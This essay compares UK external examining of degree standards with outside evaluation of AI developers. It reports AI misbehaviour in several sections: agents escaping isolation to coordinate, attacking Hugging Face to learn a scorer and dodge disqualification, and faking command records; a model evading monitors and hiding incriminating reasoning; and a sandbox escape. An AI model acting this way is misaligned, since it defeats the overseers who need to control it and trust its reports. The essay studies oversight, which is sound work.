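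0.2 × 62 + 0.8 × 71 = 69.2

That is still a 2:1, but many universities have a borderline rule. St Mary's University, Twickenham, used to move up students who were within two points of a boundary if at least half their final-year credits were in the higher class. Four of this student's six final-year marks are above 70, so under that rule the 69.2 becomes a first.

Now suppose the university also drops the weakest module from each year. The yearly averages rise to 64.4 and 73.

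| | Equal weights | 20:80 weights |
|---|---|---|
| All modules count | 66.5: 2:1 | 69.2: 2:1, or a first with the borderline rule |
| Weakest module in each year dropped | 68.7: 2:1, or a first with the borderline rule | 71.3: first |

Giving the final year more weight lowers some students' results. A student who averaged 71 in the second year and 62 in the final year would fall from 66.5 to 63.8. But a student can't lose by having the lowest mark dropped or by being awarded the better of two calculations. An external examiner who had approved all 12 marks would have had no reason to object in any of the four cases.

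### Who checks the algorithm

External examiners have no control over marks once they enter the algorithm, as Advance HE pointed out in 2019. According to QAA's 2022 research, universities ask only a third of external examiners even to comment on the algorithm. Stott adds that quality staff tended to think such comments inappropriate. Institutional examiners on awards boards are little help, because they check decisions against the regulations, and that can't reveal a fault in the regulations.

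Meanwhile, universities were changing their algorithms. In the Higher Education Academy's 2015 survey, 40% of quality officers said their institution had done so in the previous five years to avoid disadvantaging its students against those at similar institutions. Another 43% said it had not, and 17% didn't know. Most of those who gave details described changes that would improve results. Universities had other motives too. One had started to count first-year marks, mainly to get first-year students more engaged.

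A university may see each of these changes as simple fairness. But if University A loosens its rules to match University B's share of firsts, University C looks harsh and has the same reason to loosen its own. The Academy concluded that results would rise in this way whether or not students achieved more. Universities also gain from the rise. A post from AHUA, the association of senior university administrators, calls it naive to suggest that degree classes don't matter for league tables and marketing.

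### Running the same marks through different rules

In September 2022 the Office for Students opened investigations into three universities whose results had risen sharply, and it published its findings in November 2025. The most informative of these is *St Mary’s University, Twickenham compliance relating to assessment and awards*. The regulator applied three sets of the university's rules to the marks of 557 students from 2021–22.

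| Rules introduced or in force in | Firsts | Firsts and 2:1s |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 28.0% | 74.5% |
| 2016–17 | 35.8% | 79.2% |
| 2021–22 | 23.4% | 74.1% |

(The regulator also gives the 79.2% as 79.5%, but its own subtractions fit the lower figure.)

About 69 of the 557 students would lose their firsts if the third set of rules replaced the second. Because teaching, ability and marking are identical in all three rows, this is much firmer evidence than the unexplained attainment in the regulator's national model, but it doesn't show which set of rules was right.

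The 2016–17 rules calculated each degree in two ways and awarded the better result. They also dropped the weakest 20 credits in both years and introduced the two-point borderline rule. St Mary's had commissioned a review that compared its share of firsts and 2:1s with other universities', and had set a target of 73% by 2025. The share rose from 61.4% to 72.8% in the first year. In 2019 the university concluded that better attainment hadn't caused the rise, but it kept the rules for new students until September 2021 and for some existing students until September 2025.

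The other two cases showed smaller differences. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inherently inflationary’ algorithms risk degree credibility* (2025), new rules at the University of West London gave 85.3% of a sample of 856 students a first or 2:1, compared with 81.7% under the old rules. At Teesside University the difference was 1.9% and not statistically significant.

The regulator found that St Mary's and West London had breached condition B4, because some of their students were still under the old rules when the current condition took effect in May 2022. It took no further action because both had already replaced those rules for new students. It judged all three universities to be at increased risk of a future breach, and the universities agreed to check whether students' work, taken as a whole, merits the degree class they receive. The regulator calls this a calibration exercise,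 though its purpose is to test an algorithm, not to align markers.

In its general report on algorithms, published the same day, the Office for Students told all universities to move away from dropping the lowest marks and from awarding the best of several results. It called both practices "inherently inflationary". It asked any university that meant to continue with either after September 2026 to say so by 31 July, and announced that universities would have to report any new algorithm expected to produce more firsts and 2:1s. It also explained that external examiners are little help here, because their checks on modules can't guarantee that the final class is right, and even a sound check of the present algorithm gives little assurance about its replacement.

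### The universities' reply

In *The Office for Students steps on to shaky ground*, David Kernohan accuses the regulator of changing the rules without consultation, under the guise of guidance. He also asks why it singled out three universities when others may use the same methods, and stresses that it found no current grade inflation at any of them. That objection is strong for Teesside but weaker for St Mary's, where the regulator could measure the effect of the old rules. Stott takes the St Mary's case as proof that the sector can correct itself, because the university changed course in 2021 in response to guidance from the sector's own bodies. That is fair, though the university had found the problem two years earlier.

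The Office for Students has since clarified that it has not banned either practice, but in *Regulating student awards*, updated in May 2026, it describes both as high risk for non-compliance. A student who fails an assessment and passes the resit usually gets only the minimum pass mark. The regulator acknowledges universities' argument that some under-represented groups have a disproportionate number of these capped marks, and that dropping the weakest modules offsets some of the damage.

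Universities also disagree about what a degree should certify. Wonkhe examined the published rules of more than 150 universities. Research-intensive ones mostly count every module in the later years, treating the degree as a summary of all the student's advanced work. About 70% of the universities created since 1992 let students drop some of their weakest work, on the view that a degree should show what a student can do at their best. Both views are reasonable, but an employer comparing two 2:1s can't tell which approach each university took.

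Wonkhe's *Superseding a bad mark isn’t the same as deleting it* (2026), published in the week of the July deadline, reports that some universities were removing the two named practices while widening their borderline zones or giving more weight to the final year. Others were apparently marking more generously. This evidence is anecdotal, as the article acknowledges. If marking has become more generous, some of the leniency has moved into the marks, and recalculating degrees with a different algorithm won't reveal it.

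The same article distinguishes ignoring a bad mark from replacing it. A university learns nothing new about a student by dropping their worst module, but it gains new evidence if the student retakes the assessment and does well. The distinction is just as useful for AI models.

### How GPT-6 Astra got from tests to release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 shows the steps between a model's test results and its release. The relevant threshold was "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems when given only a broad goal.

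| Step | OpenAI's account | What outsiders saw |
|---|---|---|
| First warning, 7 August | Early results mean OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical | The announcement, which named no outside tester |
| Further tests, August | Astra builds working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | AISI and Apollo ran tests of their own on the model |
| Threshold, 1 September | Astra is Critical | OpenAI's published conclusion |
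| Safeguards, 1 September | The safeguards are sufficient for release | Outside testers attacked some safeguards; OpenAI judged whether they were enough |
| Release, 3 September | Wide release, with the most advanced cyber abilities restricted | The announcement and a system card |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing the model's capabilities, but it did not promise them a part in deciding whether the safeguards were adequate.

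OpenAI seems to have applied the threshold strictly. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether models can turn known flaws into attacks. The company suspected that some of the test's material had leaked into training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a single piece of browser software. Astra did well on that too, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI could have stopped at "cannot rule out", but it placed the model at the highest level, even though doing so required stronger safeguards and it had already delayed parts of the model's development and release.

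The next step left much more room for judgement, because OpenAI required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but published no figure for what would count as insufficient. Some of its evidence was impressive. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations designed to get models to break into surrounding systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did.

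Whether 91.5% is enough depends on how an attacker behaves. Someone who makes ten separate attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, has the following chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59%

The real risk could be much lower, because OpenAI has further protections, such as automated monitoring and restrictions on suspicious accounts. It could also be higher, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure. We can't tell which from the test result, just as we can't tell from an average of 69.2 whether a student deserves a first.

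OpenAI also had to weigh good results against bad ones. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI disclosed these findings and released the model. An outsider could accept every figure and still think the release was a mistake, because nobody has published a rule for how large an improvement in behaviour makes up for weaker monitoring.

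A classification algorithm is explicit, so anyone with the marks can rerun it, which is how the regulator found the effect at St Mary's. An outsider can't rerun a developer's judgement about safeguards, and can at most ask for the reasoning and look for weak points. METR has done this in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, though at least two of those reviews appeared when the model was already in public use.

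Outsiders can also find a problem without a say in how its severity is rated. While testing Claude Mythos 5.1, an outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated it low severity. That rating may well be right, but the partner had in effect supplied the mark, and the company decided how much it counted.

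### When developers revise their frameworks

Developers have also changed the rules that connect test results to decisions. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, its own restrictions prevent less harm. It hasn't invoked the clause in its statements about Astra.

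Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3 no longer committed it to pause unilaterally, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company offered regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals instead. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

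Critics reply that a promise to pause is worth having only if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic already had rivals when it first made the commitment in 2023, so competition in 2026 was foreseeable. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had read a draft of the new policy, raised a different concern, that without fixed thresholds that trigger action, danger could build up gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

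These revisions can be examined with the regulator's method at St Mary's, which is to hold the results fixed, change the rules and see whether the outcome changes. By this test, both companies loosened their rules. OpenAI's clause would let it release the same model, with the same test results, under weaker safeguards because of something another company did. Anthropic can now continue in cases where its old policy would have required it to stop.

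A looser rule can still be justified for AI, and OpenAI's clause has a better rationale than the rules at St Mary's did. A degree certifies one student's achievement, which doesn't depend on how many firsts another university awards, so comparisons with competitors were the wrong kind of evidence for St Mary's to use. A safety framework is supposed to reduce danger to the public, which does depend on what other developers release. If anyone can already download a model that designs cyberattacks, OpenAI does less to protect the public by withholding the same ability.

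The rationale weakens once several developers adopt it. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and three developers are at 80 when a fourth releases a model at 40. Each of the three could then justify anything above 40. If the fourth later drops to 20, the others can lower their safeguards again, and nothing in the rule makes them raise them afterwards. The Higher Education Academy described the same spiral among universities. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

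Anthropic's revision is closer to a university that marks honestly but lets failing students graduate than to grade inflation. Grade inflation misleads people by attaching a better label to the same work, whereas Anthropic has undertaken to keep reporting the risk even when it goes ahead. Anyone who read a failing student's transcript would know that the student had failed, but the degree would no longer keep incompetent people out of a profession. The critics are therefore right that the public lost a protection. Whether the public got useful information in return depends on how candid the risk reports are. METR found that one of them rested on inadequate evidence, which is a reason not to assume that they are candid.

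Other revisions are improvements. When OpenAI replaced a leaked test with a fresh one, it gained new evidence about the model, much as a university does about a student who retakes an assessment. Later in September, OpenAI updated some of the alignment tests in Astra's system card. It noted the change in the main text and added the model's results on the new versions in an appendix.

Developers could do the same for their frameworks. OpenAI's first edition, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk score was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The 2025 edition dropped that score, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra would have passed under the original rule. A developer that revises its framework could publish the verdict on its next model under both editions. If the verdicts differed, it would have to explain why the newer one was better.

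## What happens when an examiner objects

An external examiner may think that a university's marks are too generous, and an AI evaluator may think that a developer's safeguards are too weak, but neither takes the final decision. If they can't persuade the people who do, what happens next depends on which of four powers they have:

- advising, which means telling the people responsible what is wrong;
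- publishing, which means telling everyone else;
- escalating, which means taking the objection to someone with authority over those people;
- blocking, which means stopping the decision until somebody has dealt with the objection.

UK external examiners can advise and escalate. Universities make their reports available to students, but examiners can't normally block an award.

### From the annual report to resignation

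Most objections go into the annual report. In the Higher Education Academy's 2015 survey, 67% of external examiners said the university had responded effectively to theirs. Another 24% didn't know or thought the question didn't apply to them, perhaps because they had only just started. Among those who gave a verdict, about 88% were satisfied. Some of the dissatisfied examiners complained that universities varied a great deal, from taking comments very seriously to ignoring them. In interviews, many examiners said that over the years they had lost power to change marks or to question students in person.

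*Review of external examining arrangements in universities and colleges in the UK* (Finch) includes a model report form with a question on whether the examiner was satisfied with the exam board's recommendations. An examiner who ticks "no" puts an objection on record but doesn't stop the awards.

Finch also recommended that every student should be able to read these reports in full. The review acknowledged that examiners might then write blander reports, but relied on their professionalism to prevent this. By 2015 most universities said they had opened the reports to students, but only 9% of students had seen one. The Academy talked to students at two universities, and none of the 18 who had heard of external examiners remembered being given a report. A critical report puts pressure on a university only if applicants, students or journalists read it. With so few readers, publication gives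 examiners a reason to soften their criticism without giving them much influence.

An examiner with a more serious concern can write confidentially to the vice-chancellor, who heads the university, and students don't see the letter. Finch recommended that the examiner complain to an outside body if the letter achieved nothing, which at the time meant QAA. In England, the Office for Students would now be the obvious choice.

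Many examiners don't seem to know about the confidential route. In the 2015 survey, 94% of quality officers said their institution told new examiners about it. Only 54% of examiners said they had been told, and 23% weren't sure. The two groups didn't come from a matched set of universities, and some examiners may have been told and forgotten. But examiners who have forgotten the route are no more likely to use it than those who never heard of it, so the examiners' figure matters more.

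An examiner's last resort is to resign. Fewer than 1% of the 602 examiners, so at most six, reported significant concerns about standards at a particular institution. Two of them, at least a third of the group, had resigned because they thought standards were very low and felt ignored. An examiner who resigns loses access to the students' work, and the university chooses the replacement.

### The changed marks at Bournemouth

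Paul Buckland, an archaeology professor at Bournemouth University, went to court after the university changed marks he had given. He was the internal marker, not the external examiner, but his case shows how late outsiders can enter a dispute about standards.

In 2006, 18 students failed an exam that Buckland had set and marked. Sixteen resat it and 14 failed, according to *Court of Appeal victory for professor in remarked exam papers row*, an account by the lecturers' union UCU. A second internal examiner had marked the papers both times, and the exam board had confirmed the results. Another member of the department then looked at the resit papers and criticised the marking. The law firm Thompsons' *Buckland v Bournemouth University Higher Education Corporation* describes how the chair of the board had a different colleague mark them again, which raised several students' marks. Some students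 moved from a clear fail into a range where they could pass. Times Higher Education's *Tribunal backs professor's stand* reports that the chair approved the new marks by "chairman's action", which allows a chair to decide on a board's behalf.

Buckland complained that the papers should have gone to an external examiner instead. An internal inquiry criticised the chair for approving the new marks without consulting him, but Buckland still resigned and claimed constructive dismissal, meaning that his employer had driven him out by breaching his contract. An employment tribunal agreed with him in 2008, but an appeal tribunal reversed that decision in 2009. The Court of Appeal found in his favour in 2010 (Newman (2010), in *Bournemouth academic’s constructive dismissal claim upheld*).

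The case was about how the university had treated Buckland, not whether his marks were right. Bournemouth says that three external examiners later reviewed the scripts and confirmed every pass. In a letter to Times Higher Education, it added that they hadn't supported his marking and that he had failed to follow its marking procedures. If the examiners could see the raised marks, those marks may have anchored their judgement. But theirs is the only outside opinion of the scripts, and it favoured the university. Buckland may well have marked too harshly and still been right that an outsider should have read the scripts before anyone changed the marks.

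His legal protection came from his employment contract. An external examiner whose advice a board ignored would probably have no similar claim, because the university promised only to consider that advice.

### Awarding degrees with marks missing

From April to September 2023, members of the lecturers' union at 145 universities refused to mark students' work, and some universities let students graduate on the marks they already had. The boycotts of summer 2026 were more local, with union branches at Nottingham, Edinburgh and elsewhere refusing to grade coursework and exams (Times Higher Education, *Hundreds of students still without marks after boycotts*, 2026). In late September hundreds of students were still waiting for marks, and some couldn't graduate.

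Suppose a history student's degree depends on six equal modules. Five have an average mark of 70.4 and nobody has marked the sixth. For an overall average of 70 the student needs:

6 × 70 − 5 × 70.4 = 68

The student has earned a first only if the unmarked sixth module deserves 68 or higher. A university that ignores that module will award a first now, while one that waits for the mark won't award a degree yet. An external examiner can check the five existing marks and say which rule seems fairer, but can't tell the board whether the sixth module deserves at least 68 without marking it.

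An examiner who thinks the board is wrong to proceed could stay away in protest, but the meeting might still go ahead, since some universities no longer require examiners to attend. The markers had no formal veto either, but they delayed degrees because the board had no marks without them. A board can do without an external examiner's opinion much more easily than it can do without marks.

### The error at Glasgow

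None of these powers helps with a problem the examiner can't see. The University of Glasgow wrongly told a geography student, Ethan Brown, that he didn't have enough credits to graduate, when he should have received a 2:1. Three months later, on what should have been his graduation day, he died by suicide. QAA's reviewers investigated how the university came to give a student the wrong result, but did not examine the circumstances of his death. *Scotland orders sector-wide assessment review after Glasgow QAA findings* (Dickinson, 2026) reports that university staff, two internal exam boards and an external exam board had all missed the error.

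When QAA visited in autumn 2025, Glasgow's schools were using 18 spreadsheet formats to calculate degree results, and the university struggled to establish which were in use where. A central tool for calculating course results was meant to cover 86% of courses by then but covered only 17.6%.

It isn't clear whether any external examiner had warned Glasgow about these problems. An internal investigation identified them in February 2025, and the university then referred itself to the Scottish Funding Council. A subject examiner could have read every geography script without seeing a student's credit record or the formulas in a spreadsheet. Even a power to block awards would not have helped unless someone had also shown the examiner how the university turned marks into results.

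Once Glasgow used the outside route, QAA published an unusually blunt report, and the university accepted all the recommendations. Scotland's complaints process can therefore produce public findings, but only if somebody notices the problem and reports it.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR called for companies to let independent researchers investigate serious incidents, or at least review the company's own investigation (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at the company over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, sets out the terms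 of the agreement in detail.

| | What METR could do | What it couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Read about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged | Search OpenAI's systems directly |
| Models | Use about $400,000 of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis | Question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved |
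| Scope | Answer seven agreed questions about the attack | Assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies |
| Publication | Publish its own report and describe its terms | Publish other non-public information that OpenAI wanted to redact |

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had discovered a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. The agents worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but expected an automated scorer to disqualify them for using the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't switched on the check the agents were trying to evade.

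The agents also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found that an agent had made its record show a different command from the one it had run. These cases were small tests, and METR might have missed a more skilful fake. Some agents also tried to edit their records afterwards, but METR found no case in which they succeeded.

METR's objections did have some success. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited it back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to a transcript. It concluded that agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the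 relevant activity on the board.

METR still had to rely on AI agents to read most of this material. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the attackers, and acknowledged that it might not have noticed if Sol had misled it. METR's understanding of the incident is therefore less certain than a reader might assume from the number of transcripts.

OpenAI's control over publication also had some effect. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained. But METR marked these changes and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Being able to say where a redaction is, and whether it matters, helps an evaluator guard against quiet censorship. METR also admitted, as it had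 after its earlier pilot, that its relations with companies affected its editing. This time, it didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

### What followed

Two weeks after METR published, Richard Blumenthal, a US senator promoting a bill to require independent audits, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive. His letter cited METR's findings and a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the data to a single week (Blumenthal, 2026). METR's account partly supports the newspaper's report. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything METR read was from 7 July or later. But METR praised OpenAI for sharing more data when asked.

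Blumenthal's stronger point was about what lay outside those dates and questions. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. METR's report did mention that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. But METR's agreement excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, so the report could not be a full account of what OpenAI's agents had been doing.

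California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had a legal power to demand evidence that METR lacked. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. That figure bears directly on the question METR had agreed not to investigate. Even so, the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, even a legal power to demand evidence doesn't guarantee quick access to it.

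Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office.

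In its defence, OpenAI also says that it "commissioned and published a separate independent report" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This evidently refers to METR's investigation, although METR took no fee and published the report itself. A company can thus present an outside report as proof of its openness even when the agreed scope left out important questions. METR had listed the questions it couldn't investigate, so readers could judge how strong that proof was.

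### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator's access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In its statement, OpenAI didn't describe what the researchers had shared.

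The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

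Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to METR can still tell it something that company policy forbids sharing, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more strictly against people whose views it finds inconvenient. Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the messages and the policy.

The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if they were fully justified. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had compiled the data it supplied. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs after contact with METR may now answer only the exact question, or refer it to a lawyer. METR could then learn much less under the same contract. The three researchers say they fear that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, but nobody has measured the effect. OpenAI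 could reduce the risk by giving staff a written rule about what they may tell an approved evaluator.

The letter was an attempt to escalate a complaint. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the researchers addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They also posted it publicly.

### Contract, law or goodwill

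AI evaluators' strongest power is the power to publish, which they hold mainly by contract. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR could always describe the scope and terms of its work, and Anthropic has since given up any veto over what METR's embedded researchers publish. A UK examiner, by contrast, normally relies on the university to release the report. METR's reports also reach people who can put pressure on a developer, as Blumenthal's letter shows, whereas few students see an examiner's report.

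AI evaluators depend much more on the developer's goodwill for the chance to advise. OpenAI decided to let METR in, set the dates and chose to invite it back. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice are expected to use outside evaluators, but the code doesn't entitle METR to enter a developer's offices after an incident.

AI evaluators have no secure way to escalate an objection. Blumenthal had to ask OpenAI when its Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and what part it had played in working with independent auditors. An external examiner, by contrast, has a recognised route to the vice-chancellor and then to an outside body. An AI evaluator can go to a regulator or the press, but confidentiality terms may prevent it from sharing the evidence. California's SB 53 protects some of a developer's employees when they report serious dangers to the authorities, but not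 outside evaluators.

No evaluator in these arrangements can block a release. METR could at most withdraw and explain why. That could embarrass a developer more than an examiner's resignation embarrasses a university, because few credible evaluators could replace METR. But the developer could still release the model in the United States, and METR would have lost its chance to examine the next one.

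## Ways to organise outside evaluation

Evaluators who work by invitation risk losing access whenever they object. British higher education has tried or considered three other arrangements. An independent body could appoint examiners from a pool, a professional or licensing body could set the standard examiners apply, or a central public body could approve courses itself. Each arrangement has at least a partial counterpart in AI.

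| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who can act on a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The examined body appoints | University or developer | University or developer; donors fund some AI evaluators | UK: the university, within national descriptions. AI: mostly the developer | University or developer |
| Independent appointment from a pool | An independent body | The same body, from pooled fees | Whoever sets it now, unless the new body takes over | University or developer, and any regulator that receives the report |
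| Professional or licensing body | Usually the university or developer; sometimes the professional body | Usually the university or developer | The professional or licensing body | That body, by withdrawing a course's accreditation or an auditor's licence |
| Central public body | The public body | Taxpayers, or fees | The public body | The public body, if the law lets it refuse or withdraw approval |

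### The developer or university appoints

The great advantage of letting the examined body choose its examiner is access. A developer will show far more to people it trusts, and METR's attacks on Anthropic's monitoring systems depended on that trust. The arrangement also needs no new law or agency.

But a developer that can choose its evaluator can usually also choose not to have one. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Google DeepMind published less about its own. Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent. The researchers knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Voluntary evaluation covers the companies most willing to take part, which may not be the ones that most need it.

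A law can close this gap while still letting developers choose their auditors. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as going significantly further than the California and New York laws. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. This applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. A first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million, which is less than 0.6% of what any covered developer earned in the previous year.

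The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditors are still writing the kind of standards that accountants already have, so a lenient auditor could plausibly claim to have met this requirement.

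Illinois will require audits but let each company choose and pay its auditor, so a company can still pick a lenient one.

### An independent body appoints from a pool

Britain has never tried having examiners for ordinary degrees appointed independently. In 1997 the Dearing Report, a national inquiry into higher education, recommended a UK-wide pool of academics recognised by QAA, from which universities would have to select their examiners. The pool could have kept out unqualified people, but a department could still have chosen the most lenient examiner in its subject.

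By 2010 a more ambitious version was under discussion, with a national register, national training and possibly standard fees paid by an independent body. Universities UK and GuildHE, which represent universities, and the QAA rejected it in their discussion paper *Review of External Examining Arrangements in the UK* (2010), which preceded the Finch Report. They argued that it would take considerable time and bureaucracy, would cut across universities' autonomy and could undermine peer review. They also thought the problems found so far were too small and isolated to justify it.

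The idea came up again in 2015, this time from people inside the system, when external examiners and quality officers made suggestions to the Higher Education Academy. They proposed a national body, standard pay, a more rigorous and independent appointment process, and firmer treatment of examiners who don't fulfil their contracts. The Academy had noted a tension between keeping universities autonomous and keeping their standards comparable. The Degree Standards Project that followed worked on training and calibration, and universities continued to choose their own examiners.

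The bureaucracy objection is serious in the UK. If Peddie's rough estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 examiners is right, and each serves four years, a national body would have to fill 2,500 to 3,750 posts a year, many in specialisms it knew little about. The claim that problems were small and isolated is weaker, because it came from bodies whose members would have lost control over appointments. The system may also have reported few problems because it was poor at detecting them. Five years later, the Academy found the system's success in safeguarding standards much less clear than most examiners and quality officers believed.

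The objection about bureaucracy hardly matters for AI, because a body assigning evaluators to a handful of developers might make a few dozen appointments a year. Finding enough qualified evaluators would be much harder.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on independent appointment comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from a firm that the plant hires and pays. The rules look strict on paper. Audit teams must renew their certification every two years and can audit no more than 15 plants a year, and their firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution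 regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

They randomly placed about half the plants under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover an honest audit with a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
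4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the likely cost of taking all the readings. Many auditors apparently didn't take them. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported only 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of the plants as just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range.

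Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest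 penalties, which include cutting off water or electricity, for plants far above the limit. About a tenth of the plants had been cut off in this way at least once in the year before the study.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which hints that the pay had an effect, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, a plant can still choose a lenient auditor even if a central fund pays. If nobody re-checks the readings, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor.

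### Would it work for AI?

Before the experiment, Gujarat required companies to be audited by firms they chose and paid, much as Illinois is about to do. It also limited repeat appointments, as British universities do. Gujarat's experience is a warning for Illinois, but Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other sectors, and AI differs from the Gujarat case in several important ways.

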